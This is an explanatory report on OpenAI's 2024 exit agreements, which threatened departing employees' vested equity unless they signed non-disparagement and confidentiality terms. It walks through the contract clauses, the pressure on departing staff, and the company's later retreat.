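# OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to cancel vested equity

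## How OpenAI paid its staff in equity, and what happened in May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told departing staff that they had to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company and to keep the contract secret. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, possibly worth millions of dollars. Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, did not. In the weeks that followed, the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologised for them, and the company released most of its former staff from the promise.

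The threat carried weight because of the way OpenAI paid people, which in turn came out of the company's unusual legal structure.

### The company in spring 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and still put the mission first.

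Their solution, which OpenAI (2019) announced that March, was a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling they negotiated in advance (100 times the investment for first-round investors), and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The design was partly meant to "attract employees with startup-like equity". All of the roughly 100 staff signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

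Five years later the nonprofit was still at the top of OpenAI's structure. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, which controlled the for-profit business. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the board resigned.

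In February 2024 OpenAI completed a deal that let employees sell some of their holdings to investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the price valued the company at $86 billion, while Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) gave the figure as $80 billion or more. The Information reported that an earlier employee sale had valued the company at roughly $27 billion, so a stake held through both sales had about tripled on paper.

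### Units and vesting

A typical OpenAI employee received a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly equity grant worth around $500,000, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. On those figures, equity made up about five-eighths of pay. Technology companies commonly pay this way. Business Insider explained that staff accept a lower starting salary than they might otherwise get in exchange for a stake that could be worth millions if the company does well. OpenAI has since relied even more on equity, with stock-based compensation averaging $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

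In 2024 this equity took the form of "profit participation units" (PPUs), each a share in OpenAI's future profits. Ordinary stock, by contrast, is a piece of the company itself, and a stock option is a right to buy stock later at an agreed price. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* compared PPUs to "profit interest units", an equity-like form of pay that some other firms use.

Staff held their units through a company called Aestas, LLC, under a contract dated 10 April 2023 (the LLC agreement). On the first page, Aestas, LLC (2023) warned holders that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. Until there were profits, a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it. Altman and the staff both still called the units "equity".

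Employees earn an equity grant gradually by staying at the company, and the portion they have earned is called vested. Under the LLC agreement's standard schedule, nothing vested during the first year, a quarter of the grant vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. For a grant of 1,200 units, 300 vested after one year and 25 more vested each month after that, so someone who left after two years had 600 vested units and lost the other 600. Each new grant started its own vesting schedule, and the company could agree different terms with any individual.

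Employees normally lose their unvested equity when they leave, and nobody in the dispute objected to that. But Vox noted that technology workers tend to regard vested equity as theirs, and think a company can no more take it back than wages it has already paid. OpenAI threatened to reduce a person's vested units to zero. The contracts called this cancellation, while the press and Altman mostly called it "clawing back" equity.

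### Why units were hard to sell

OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their units on a stock market, as Google employees can with Google stock. The LLC agreement also barred holders from transferring any part of their interest without the company's consent. A transfer was void if, for instance, it pushed the number of holders above 2,000 or made the company a publicly traded partnership for tax purposes.

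The remaining way for employees to sell was a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity may sell to approved buyers, usually at one fixed price and before a deadline. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the buyers in the February 2024 tender offer, which OpenAI had planned for 2023 but postponed after the board fired Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now worth $80 billion* described the deal as a way to get cash to employees who otherwise had no easy way to sell. In a later sale, which Goldman (2024) reported that December in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered $210 a share. Each person could sell at most $10 million of vested holdings, and everyone eligible had until 24 December to decide.

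Under the LLC agreement, the manager of Aestas, OpenAI GP, decided when a tender offer took place, how many units people could sell, at what price, and who could take part. Former employees therefore had reason to fear that OpenAI might cancel their vested units, or that it might leave the units alone but never let them sell. If they could never sell, they would still hold a claim on profits, but those profits may never come and they would have no way to turn the claim into money.

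### Promises of silence

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal confidential information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that many technology companies routinely ask for one. Few of OpenAI's critics minded that the company wanted to keep its research private.

Non-disparagement goes further, because it is a promise not to make damaging statements about a company even if they are true, and wherever the information came from. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, wrote that a former employee could be in breach for telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor. Her posts are collected in *OpenAI Exodus*, a compilation of that week's news and reactions. In the same compilation, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that defamation law already gives companies a remedy against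 damaging falsehoods. Non-disparagement therefore mostly adds protection from criticism that is true or a matter of opinion.

In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily waives legal claims against the employer over anything that happened up to the day they left. OpenAI's staff had agreed when they joined to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or have their units cancelled, and nobody Piper spoke to at the company had given the requirement much thought. But the document that OpenAI presented as a general release also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

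One of those confidentiality terms barred people who signed the agreement from even acknowledging that it existed, according to Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. A promise to keep trade secrets protects knowledge that would help a competitor, such as how a company trains its models, and the person who makes it can normally say they are under an NDA. Keeping the agreement itself secret protects no such knowledge, and it prevents outsiders from telling whether a former employee has no complaints or has agreed not to voice them. It also hides the terms from colleagues who have yet to resign and from people deciding whether to take a job. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from shortly after the story broke, put the number of people under the restriction in the hundreds and added that many current employees had not realised it existed.

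It is harder to say how unusual this was, since contracts of this kind are meant to be secret. In the reactions that *OpenAI Exodus* gathered, the AI researcher Adam Gleave could think of no other technology company that did anything similar. Neel Nanda, another researcher, was outraged by the arrangement as a whole but believed that a ban on mentioning a non-disparagement agreement was fairly standard. Their views do not entirely conflict, because Gleave objected partly to the fact that OpenAI's employees learned of the terms only when they were leaving.

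The secrecy also explains why observers spent days guessing at what two departing leaders were not saying. On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike both quit. They had jointly led its superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever spoke warmly of the company as he left. Leike's announcement said only "I resigned," as *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the next morning. Leike explained his departure on 17 May, when he publicly criticized OpenAI's safety culture. Piper's article appeared the same day.

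### Timeline

- 2019: OpenAI's provision for cancelling equity dates from this year, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told staff in a message that leaked to Vox.
- 10 April 2023: Altman signs the LLC agreement of Aestas, LLC, which includes the 60-day rule.
- April 2024: Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI, on or before the 18th, without signing the exit contract.
- 14 May 2024: OpenAI (2024) announces Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigns within hours.
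- 17 May 2024: Vox publishes Piper's report on the exit terms.
- 18 May 2024: Altman apologises on X, writing that he had not known of the provision.
- 22 May 2024: Vox publishes company documents, some with executives' signatures, and Altman and other leaders take questions at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).
- 23 May 2024: OpenAI writes to former employees that it will not cancel vested units, and confirms that it is releasing most of them from non-disparagement.
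- June 2024: OpenAI tells staff that current and former employees will take part equally in its yearly tender offers, according to a CNBC report from that month that Goldman quotes.

The units no longer exist. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, everyone with equity in the business has held the same type of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### What remained in dispute

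Nobody disputes the order of events. People disagree about how the exit terms affected those who signed them and the few who refused, whether a court would have enforced the terms, and who at OpenAI knew about them. Altman wrote that he did not know, but his signature is on the LLC agreement. The May 2024 release covered most former employees but not all, so it is also unclear how much of the damage the company repaired.

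OpenAI's main defence has been that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the company would not have carried out the threat, because a person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign.

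## What the exit documents said

The LLC agreement, which governed the units, already required an employee who resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024 to sign a document. The general release was that document, and the separation letter reminded the employee of the duty to sign. The published pages of the LLC agreement do not mention disparagement, and the general release presents keeping vested units as a benefit, so a person who read only one of the two could easily miss how they worked together.

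Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and reproduced the ones it thought the public should see. Its excerpt of the LLC agreement includes the cover, all of section 7 (on transfers and withdrawals) and the signature page, but not the definitions. The missing definitions include "Cause" and "Fair Market Value", which bear directly on how much power the company had.

The separation letter refers to units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, a separate company that held a matching stake in Aestas, LLC. Section 7 of the Aestas, LLC agreement treated each of the Management Company's unit holders as if they held a stake directly, so one person's departure affected only that person's share. The Management Company's own agreement does not appear to be public and may contain further powers over equity.

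### What happened to a person's units on leaving

People who held units were legally "members" of the company, much as people who hold stock are shareholders. Quitting OpenAI did not automatically end their membership, but Section 7.3(b) allowed the company to force out members who no longer worked there.

In the separation letter, OpenAI (2024) told the employee that the manager of Aestas Management Company "hereby deems you a 'Withdrawn Member'" as of the last day of work, whatever the equity contracts might otherwise provide. The 60-day limit for signing a release ran from the moment a person became a withdrawn member, so this sentence determined when the 60 days began. It is easy to miss in a letter that also covers key cards, laptops and health insurance.

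Under section 7.4, a withdrawn member became an "assignee". Assignees still received their share of any profits the company paid out but had almost no other rights. They could not vote or see the company's books, and leaving did not entitle them to any payment. An assignee who suspected that the company had underpaid could hire an accounting firm to check, at most once a year and at the assignee's own expense. The firm could report only whether all the payments had arrived.

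Unvested units were cancelled at the same moment under section 7.5(a), leaving only the vested units. On the standard schedule in section 7.5(b), half of a four-year grant had vested after two years.

### Sixty days to sign a release

Section 7.5(c) put vested units at risk. Unless someone who left signed and delivered a general release within 60 days, their units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". The clause refers to "Units" in general, but it could only cancel vested ones because the unvested units were already gone.

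Cancellation took effect from the day the person left, and the person had to return any profits the company had paid out on the units since then. The rule also covered employees who died, whose estates had the same 60 days to sign.

As written, section 7.5(c) made cancellation of the units automatic once the company determined that someone had failed to deliver a proper release. Other parts of section 7 often let the company decide "in its sole and absolute discretion", but 7.5(c) has no such wording about cancelling the units. If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested units, as it has maintained, it did not apply this clause to anyone who refused to sign.

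The contract required a person who left to sign a release of claims against Aestas and its other members, covering matters relating to the company up to the day of leaving. That is an ordinary waiver. But the same clause said the release must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI draft the document itself. Whether this wording allowed OpenAI to require a promise of silence is a legal question, and courts have rules about it.

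Under 7.5(c), the company could not require a release that reduced a leaver's right to indemnification, meaning the right to have the company cover certain losses and legal costs. The release also could not take away profit payments that the company should already have made but had withheld through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or reduce the leaver's rights over anything that happened after they left.

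### Cancelling the units of people the company removed

A separate clause, 7.5(d), let the company cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed a release. Vox described it as a power to reduce any terminated employee's vested equity to zero. The published text is narrower in one way and wider in another. The power depends on why the company removed the person, and section 7.3(b) lists six grounds for removal.

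| Ground for removing a member under 7.3(b) | Could the company then cancel vested units under 7.5(d)? |
|---|---|
| (1) Neither the member nor a "family affiliate" still worked for OpenAI | No |
| (2) The company decided in good faith that keeping the member would be materially adverse to its interests or those of its affiliates, or "Cause" existed | Yes |
| (3) The member used or disclosed information in breach of section 6.9 | No |
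| (4) Keeping the member would break the law or create heavy legal, tax or regulatory burdens | No |
| (5) The member had joined in breach of the transfer rules, or had broken certain assurances | Yes |
| (6) The member had more than 10 beneficial owners | Yes |

Ground 1 is the end of someone's employment, and 7.5(d) does not cover it, so an engineer laid off in a reorganisation would have kept their vested units after signing the release. Leaking is not listed either, which is odd, although the company could probably have called a serious leak materially adverse and used ground 2.

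Only Ground 2 could have worried a critic. The company had to act in good faith, but the test was its own view of its interests. The wording doesn't require a dismissal, so the ground could apply to someone who had resigned or who still worked there. A senior researcher whose public warnings put off investors might well have met it. Once the company had removed someone on this ground, it could cancel their equity at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could also backdate the cancellation to the time of the person's conduct and demand the return of any profits it had paid out since.

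It is less clear whether OpenAI could have used ground 2 against someone who had already left. Section 7.5(d) covers people the company removed on that ground, and the separation letter had already withdrawn ordinary leavers as members because their employment had ended. But the agreement treats assignees as members for some limited purposes, so lawyers could have argued either way. Vox may also have had a firmer basis for its description in pages it did not publish, such as the definition of "Cause".

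### Buying units back, or keeping people out of a sale

Signing the release protected the units from section 7.5(c), but the company kept other powers over them. Under section 7.8(g), it could buy out any assignee at any time, without giving a reason, for cash equal to the units' fair market value. Section 7.4 made every withdrawn member an assignee, so the buyout power covered everyone who had left on the terms of the separation letter.

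How much of a threat this was depends on the missing definition of fair market value. A forced purchase at the price investors paid in the February 2024 tender offer would have been unwelcome to someone who expected the value to rise, but hardly ruinous. Mowshowitz, in *openai fallout* (2024), wrote that OpenAI's official fair market value was $0. At that price, the company could have taken the units for nothing, which would have had the same effect as cancelling them. Mowshowitz seemed to doubt that OpenAI could get away with it, and the published pages don't confirm the figure.

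Section 7.9, which gave OpenAI GP control over tender offers, provided only that fully vested units "may be eligible" for sale. It set no standard for choosing who could take part and did not mention the release, so signing the release gave nobody a right to sell, and refusing to sign did not in itself rule anyone out.

Section 7.2 required the company's consent for any other transfer. One former employee wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had not let them donate their units, put them in a charitable fund or give them to a colleague.

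### What OpenAI gave in return

A contract normally binds only if each side gives something, which lawyers call consideration. In an exit agreement, the employer often gives severance pay. In paragraph 1 of the general release, OpenAI offered only that the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". Under paragraph 2, the employee agreed that this was the entire consideration, that they had no right to any other equity, and that even those units depended on the agreement staying in effect.

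So the employee's payment was property they already had, and it looked like a payment only because the LLC agreement had put it at risk. The words "if any" suggest that OpenAI had the same form ready for people with no vested units, who would have received nothing of monetary value for signing it.

The employee made nearly all the promises, although the introduction refers to "mutual covenants". OpenAI gave up no claims against the employee and made no promise about what it would say about the person afterwards.

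OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements before it threatened departing employees' equity. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a nonprofit, signed one when they left. It did not threaten their equity because they had none.

### Legal claims and complaints to the government

Most of the general release is a waiver of legal claims. In paragraph 6, the employee gave up nearly every claim against OpenAI arising from anything that happened up to the date of the agreement. The listed claims included unpaid bonuses, discrimination, fraud, defamation, retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". The waiver also covered claims against OpenAI's officers, staff, equity holders, affiliates and attorneys. The employee kept a few claims that the law does not let anyone waive, such as those for workers' compensation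 and unemployment benefits.

The release also covered claims the employee did not yet know about. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release does not extend to unknown claims that would have changed the person's mind about settling, but the employee waived that protection in paragraph 7. As the agreement was written, an employee who discovered a year later that OpenAI had underpaid them would have had no claim.

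Section 7.5(c) of the LLC agreement barred the company from demanding a release of rights over events after the person left, but the release in paragraph 6 of the exit agreement covered events up to the date of that agreement. An employee who signed a week after leaving therefore also gave up claims over that week, including any about how OpenAI behaved while seeking the signature.

Under paragraph 5, the employee promised not to sue over any released claim but could still file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. The paragraph names the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination, and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles workers' rights to organise. Because the exception begins "Nothing herein shall preclude", it overrides the secrecy terms elsewhere in the document. The exception does not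 mention Congress, foreign regulators or the press.

The employee could go to an agency but gave up money that might result. Paragraph 5 waives any right to "monetary or other recovery" if an agency or anyone else pursues a claim on the employee's behalf. Paragraph 20, on arbitration, has a similar waiver but limits it to recovery "from OpenAI". The difference could matter to a whistleblower because some agencies pay rewards out of their own funds, and only paragraph 20's wording clearly lets the employee collect them. An employee considering a report had good reason to ask a lawyer which paragraph governed.

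Any dispute over the agreement went to private arbitration in San Francisco, under California law. The two sides split the arbitrator's costs, and the loser paid the winner's legal fees. The risk of having to pay OpenAI's legal fees was alone a reason for an individual not to test what the agreement allowed.

### What people could no longer say

Three paragraphs limited what a signer could say. Paragraph 12 was about OpenAI's confidential information, paragraph 14 about criticism, and paragraph 10 about the agreement itself.

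When they joined, employees had promised to protect confidential information, and paragraph 19 kept that agreement in force. Paragraph 12 repeated the promise with a long list of examples, which included trade secrets and computer programs but also "policies", "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies". Somebody worried about a company's safety record would want to talk about the last four. The paragraph covered only information "of a confidential or secret nature", but an employee could not always be sure what that included. Disclosing any of it required written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer.

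The non-disparagement clause therefore added fewer restrictions than it might seem. A former employee who had signed said in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that confidentiality already ruled out criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. That seems broadly right, though it leaves out many opinions and impressions that are neither public facts nor secrets, such as "I did not trust the leadership."

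In paragraph 14 the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI or anyone connected with it to any third party. The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date. But it covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", a qualification most accounts leave out. Piper's example of a breach, telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor, is doubtful on this wording because a private complaint is not obviously calculated to harm anyone's reputation. OpenAI could much more easily have argued that an article or social media post broke the agreement.

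The same paragraph exempts rights that nobody can sign away, in particular "protected concerted activity" under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. The law might have protected two former colleagues who discussed their exit terms. But the clause does not explain what the law covers, so a reader without a lawyer would have learned little from it. Signers could also comply with an order from a court or agency, as long as they promptly told OpenAI's human resources department.

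Paragraph 14 opens with another promise, not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, job candidates, founders, suppliers and investors, among others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took this to forbid anything that might damage the company's business or lower its value. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements, thought it was meant only to stop people stealing business relationships. The post added his objection on 1 June 2024 and acknowledged that he might be right.

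The text supports Hilton on the larger point, because it protects particular relationships and not the company's value. Publishing a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models performed badly would not be interference in any ordinary sense. But his reading may be too generous about job candidates. Telling a friend with an offer from OpenAI to turn it down plainly interferes with a relationship with a prospective employee, and former employees often give that sort of advice.

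Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms and the settlement amount "completely confidential", "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and immediate family, defined as a spouse or domestic partner, parents and children, but was liable if any of them repeated the terms to somebody else. The paragraph also exempted disclosures that the law requires, labour rights that nobody can waive, and information about sexual harassment, unless the employee was the accused.

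Piper described a ban on even acknowledging the agreement, which goes further than the wording of paragraph 10. Read literally, the paragraph makes the terms and the amount confidential but does not mention the agreement's existence. A person could perhaps have said "I signed an exit agreement", but saying "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have revealed a term, the part the public needed to know. At least one former employee read the paragraph as strictly as Piper did. The commenter who had worked there in 2017 stayed quiet even after OpenAI lifted the ban on disparagement, because mentioning this would have revealed that the ban had existed, and spoke only after asking the company for permission.

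Paragraph 11 set the penalties for a breach. If OpenAI established one, it could recover its legal fees and anything it had given the employee under the agreement, including the equity. It could also claim damages, with no upper limit. The right to take back equity applied to "a breach of this Agreement", which did not have to be serious. Under this wording, an employee could have lost her units because her father told a neighbour about her exit terms. The promises of silence had no end date, so the equity would have stayed at risk indefinitely.

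The paragraph also penalises breaches of "non-competition" obligations "set forth in this Agreement", but the agreement contains none. Elsewhere the agreement refers to OpenAI's "founders" and "portfolio companies", terms that fit an investment firm better than an AI laboratory. Somebody may have adapted a template without removing everything that did not apply. That would help explain the strange clauses, but somebody had to add the units in paragraph 1, which are particular to OpenAI.

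### Seven days

The separation letter contains only the 60-day limit. Paragraph 24, near the end of the general release, set a much shorter one, making the document "null and void" unless the employee signed within seven days. The paragraph does not specify when the seven days began, but it was presumably when the employee received the document.

A departing employee had 60 days to deliver a release and keep their units, but only seven days to accept this particular document. Someone who received it on their last day and let the week pass still had 53 days, under the text, to deliver a release, but needed OpenAI's cooperation to do so. They could ask for another copy, which nothing in the published pages obliged OpenAI to send. Or they could write an ordinary waiver of claims, as 7.5(c) describes, which OpenAI could reject as unacceptable.

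Mowshowitz, following Piper, objected that a company cannot impose a one-week deadline on someone whose original contract allowed 60 days. A lawyer who drafts such agreements contacted Mowshowitz to argue that OpenAI's terms were mostly standard practice, but considered seven days highly unusual and unacceptable. The lawyer said 21 days was more typical, since that leaves time to consult someone. In paragraph 9, the employee confirmed that they had acted without duress and had either used a lawyer or decided not to.

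### An illustration: what happens to $1 million

In a hypothetical case, an engineer receives a single $2 million grant on the standard four-year schedule and resigns after exactly 24 months, when half of it, $1 million, has vested. The engineer loses the unvested $1 million on the last day of work, whatever they do next. This example assumes that the units' value stays the same and that OpenAI applies every term as written, whether or not a court or arbitrator would have allowed it.

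If the engineer signs within the week, the $1 million in units stays in the account, and neither side pays anything. To turn the units into cash, the engineer has to wait for a tender offer and get OpenAI's permission to join it, unless the company decides to buy them back first. By signing, the engineer gives up the right to sue over almost anything that happened in those two years and agrees not to criticise the company publicly.

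An engineer who refuses to sign loses the $1 million on day 60. If OpenAI paid out $20,000 in profits on the units on day 30, the engineer must repay that too. But the engineer keeps every legal claim against the company and makes no new promises. The confidentiality agreement from the first day of work still applies, but it allows criticism that reveals no confidential information.

Suppose the engineer signs, waits three years, and then publishes an article calling OpenAI's management reckless. The company has to prove a breach, which it would not have needed to do if the engineer had refused to sign. If it succeeds, it can take back the $1 million in units. If the engineer also has to pay $200,000 for the company's legal fees and $300,000 in damages, the total loss is $1.5 million, compared with $1 million for refusing at the start. The engineer also does not get back the legal claims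 from paragraph 6.

The outcome is harder to predict if the engineer has already sold the units. Paragraph 11 lets OpenAI recover "payments" and equity, but it does not specify whether the company could demand the money an outside investor had paid for the units. A former employee who wanted to speak freely would have been safer selling first, but OpenAI decided who could sell.

### Differences between versions

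OpenAI gave departing employees different versions of the exit documents, and Vox added three versions to its article on 23 May 2024. The paragraph numbers above come from one of them, a 2024 set for an employee who had resigned, so people who signed another version may have made somewhat different promises. The terms were in use until shortly before the story broke. Mowshowitz noted that Piper had shown similar language in documents from as late as 29 April 2024.

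One former employee declined to sign the first set of documents and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent a second set. The most important difference Vox reported was in the warning about losing vested units. A person who did not sign would now "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", or in any other sale the company might arrange. OpenAI described signing as "required by company policy".

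This threat relied on section 7.9 instead of 7.5(c). An engineer who refused to sign on these terms would still have $1 million in the account, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had cancelled nothing. But the engineer could not sell any of it while the company held to its position. Unlike the power in 7.5(c), the power to choose who took part in a sale had no 60-day limit and did not end when someone signed.

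## What the company told people who were leaving

OpenAI gave departing employees a contract and answered their questions about it by email. In replies sent in spring 2024, its representatives refused people more time and warned them about their equity.

Nearly everything the public knows about these emails comes from Piper, who read them for Vox and quoted a few sentences. Business Insider, Gizmodo and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* soon reported the same pressure on departing staff, but all three relied on Vox and added no independent evidence.

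Before her first article, Piper emailed OpenAI describing what she had heard about the threat to vested equity and asking to see the agreement. She got no reply. OpenAI did respond to the second article. It apologised, and in the statements Vox printed, it did not deny that its representatives had written the emails.

The emails probably don't come from typical departing employees. In a podcast interview, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Piper told the technology writer Patrick McKenzie that OpenAI strongly encouraged people with concerns to discuss them by phone. The former employees who ended up with useful records replied that they preferred email. They listed the terms they objected to, wrote that they did not believe they had to sign a contract with those terms, and offered to sign right away if the terms were removed.

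Few people do this, especially when dealing with longtime colleagues they consider friends. Those who agreed to a phone call may have no record of what they heard, and OpenAI's staff could have been gentler or blunter on the phone than in writing. McKenzie, who disclosed having many friends at OpenAI, gave another reason records are scarce at any company. People who leave return their laptops and lose access to their work accounts, so unless they kept copies elsewhere, only the employer still has the correspondence.

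### One week to decide

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to go through them. A representative replied, "The General Release and Separation Agreement requires your signature within 7 days."

A second employee asked for two more weeks, which would have made three in all, well within the 60 days in the LLC agreement. The representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

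The phrase "could impact your equity" is milder and vaguer than the contract, which provided for cancellation. The phrase could equally mean losing the chance to sell. An employee would have needed a lawyer to work out which it meant, and people who wanted more time said they needed it partly to find a lawyer.

The LLC agreement required everyone who left to sign a release, but not within a week. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether OpenAI's conduct was "by the book" or standard in the industry. One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

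At least one refusal appears to have come from an OpenAI lawyer, who also seems to have discouraged the former employee from consulting their own lawyer. A company lawyer is much less likely than a junior member of the human resources staff to have been unaware of the 60-day rule.

The deadline was less strict than OpenAI made it sound. According to the correspondence Piper published, the company extended it when people kept asking, and it is not known to have treated anyone's units as lost because the week had run out. But this helped only the people who doubted what OpenAI had told them, because those who believed the email and signed within the week never learned that they could have had more time.

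Piper thought many of those who signed would have refused if OpenAI had offered ordinary severance pay in return for their silence, because a well-paid AI researcher can turn that down and find another job. It was much harder to risk losing millions of dollars in equity that they believed they had already earned.

### How many people got the same warning

Two refused requests are not enough to establish a policy on deadlines, but there is better evidence that OpenAI routinely threatened equity. The representative said this was "true for everyone", and the warning also appeared in the separation letter, which reads like a form letter. Piper told McKenzie that every former employee she had spoken to who had left in the last seven or eight years had heard that OpenAI would cancel their units unless they signed.

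That can't be right for the earliest of those years, because OpenAI's staff had no equity to lose before 2019. Her account is more credible for later departures, but she did not say how many people she had interviewed, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk to her.

A court declaration also gives some support to Vox's reporting. In the declaration, made for a federal court in April 2025 and reported by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov referred to the company's practice of "forcing departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements". Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

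Piper did not find out who at OpenAI decided what to tell people who were leaving. McKenzie, who declined to comment on OpenAI, argued that at companies in general the human resources employee who deals with a leaver is usually junior, follows instructions from above, and may give harmful advice without meaning to. If that was true at OpenAI, the people who wrote the emails may have understood the contracts only slightly better than the people who received them. But somebody more senior would have had to write their instructions.

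OpenAI was still using the restrictive terms on 29 April 2024, the date of the latest documents that Piper made public. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in May that "The team did catch this ~month ago", which would put the discovery in the second half of April. By that account, OpenAI may have sent those documents a few days before or after noticing the problem.

OpenAI could have stopped sending out the old contract within a few days, even if that may not have been enough time to redraft it. OpenAI has also said it made the discovery in February. If so, it had two months to act and still presented people with the old terms.

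### A new threat for someone who refused

One former employee, whom Vox did not name, refused to sign his first set of documents. He hired a lawyer and challenged the legality of the whole arrangement.

OpenAI did not try to defend it and instead sent him the second set, with its threat to keep him out of tender offers. He called what he had encountered a "legal retaliation toolbox". OpenAI cited the LLC agreement as the source of its authority, so Piper read it and found Altman's signature on the last page.

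The new warning was firmer than the emails, in which OpenAI had told other people that refusing "could impact" their equity. It told this man that he "will not be eligible" to sell. It also introduced the exclusion with the words "among other things", so it had not ruled out cancelling the units as well. The exclusion applied only to sales OpenAI arranged "as a private company", so he might have had another way to sell if OpenAI ever listed its shares on a stock market.

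We can only guess why OpenAI changed its approach. One possible reason is that the second threat was harder to challenge in court. Cancelling someone's units takes away pay they have earned, which gives them a clear loss to sue over. Someone left out of a sale keeps all their units, and the LLC agreement gave OpenAI broad discretion over who could sell. OpenAI may instead have decided the first threat was wrong, but in that case it could have dropped it without making another.

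Vox did not report whether the man signed the second set of documents or whether OpenAI ever kept him out of a sale. Vox described this change of approach only in his case, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had a standard response to people who hired lawyers or improvised in his case.

### Why units are worth little to someone who cannot sell

A person excluded from tender offers would still have had a claim on any profits OpenAI made. But Piper told McKenzie that tender offers were "really it" for anyone who wanted to turn their units into money, since nobody expected a stock market listing by any particular date.

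The sales were also irregular and secret. According to Piper, people could not share any details of a tender offer, including that it had happened. Someone OpenAI had left out might not have known they had missed one.

To illustrate the loss, suppose two former employees each hold units worth $1 million at the latest sale price, the price stays the same, and both discount future money at 10% a year. The first signed and expects to sell in a year, so her units are worth about $909,000 to her today. The second refused to sign and thinks he has an even chance of being able to sell in ten years, and otherwise never will. His units are worth about $193,000 to him today.

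If the price rises by 10% a year, the growth cancels out the cost of waiting. Her units are then worth the full $1 million to her and his are worth $500,000. So exclusion is less drastic than cancellation for someone patient and confident in OpenAI's future. It is worse for someone who needs the money soon. McKenzie mentioned people who want to buy a house but find that mortgage lenders do not accept paper wealth.

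Excluding someone from sales is also easier to reverse than cancelling their units. The company can offer to let the person back in before each new sale if they sign, and so keeps leverage that it would lose by cancelling the units.

### OpenAI's answer

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had kept former employees out of sales in this way, or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work" and added, "we don't expect that to change."

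Many people who leave OpenAI go to competitors, and the spokesperson answered one reasonable worry by denying that the company had barred them from selling or made them accept a lower price for that reason. But OpenAI had told the man who hired a lawyer that he could not sell unless he signed, regardless of where he worked next. The spokesperson did not deny that OpenAI had sent this warning or explain who had approved it.

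OpenAI's past practice of letting former employees sell at the same price also offers little reassurance. If almost everyone who left had signed, OpenAI could have let all of them sell at that price and still have intended to shut out the next person who refused. The answer also covered only the price, not whether former employees could sell as much as current staff. "We don't expect that to change" is a prediction, so OpenAI could change the practice without breaking a promise.

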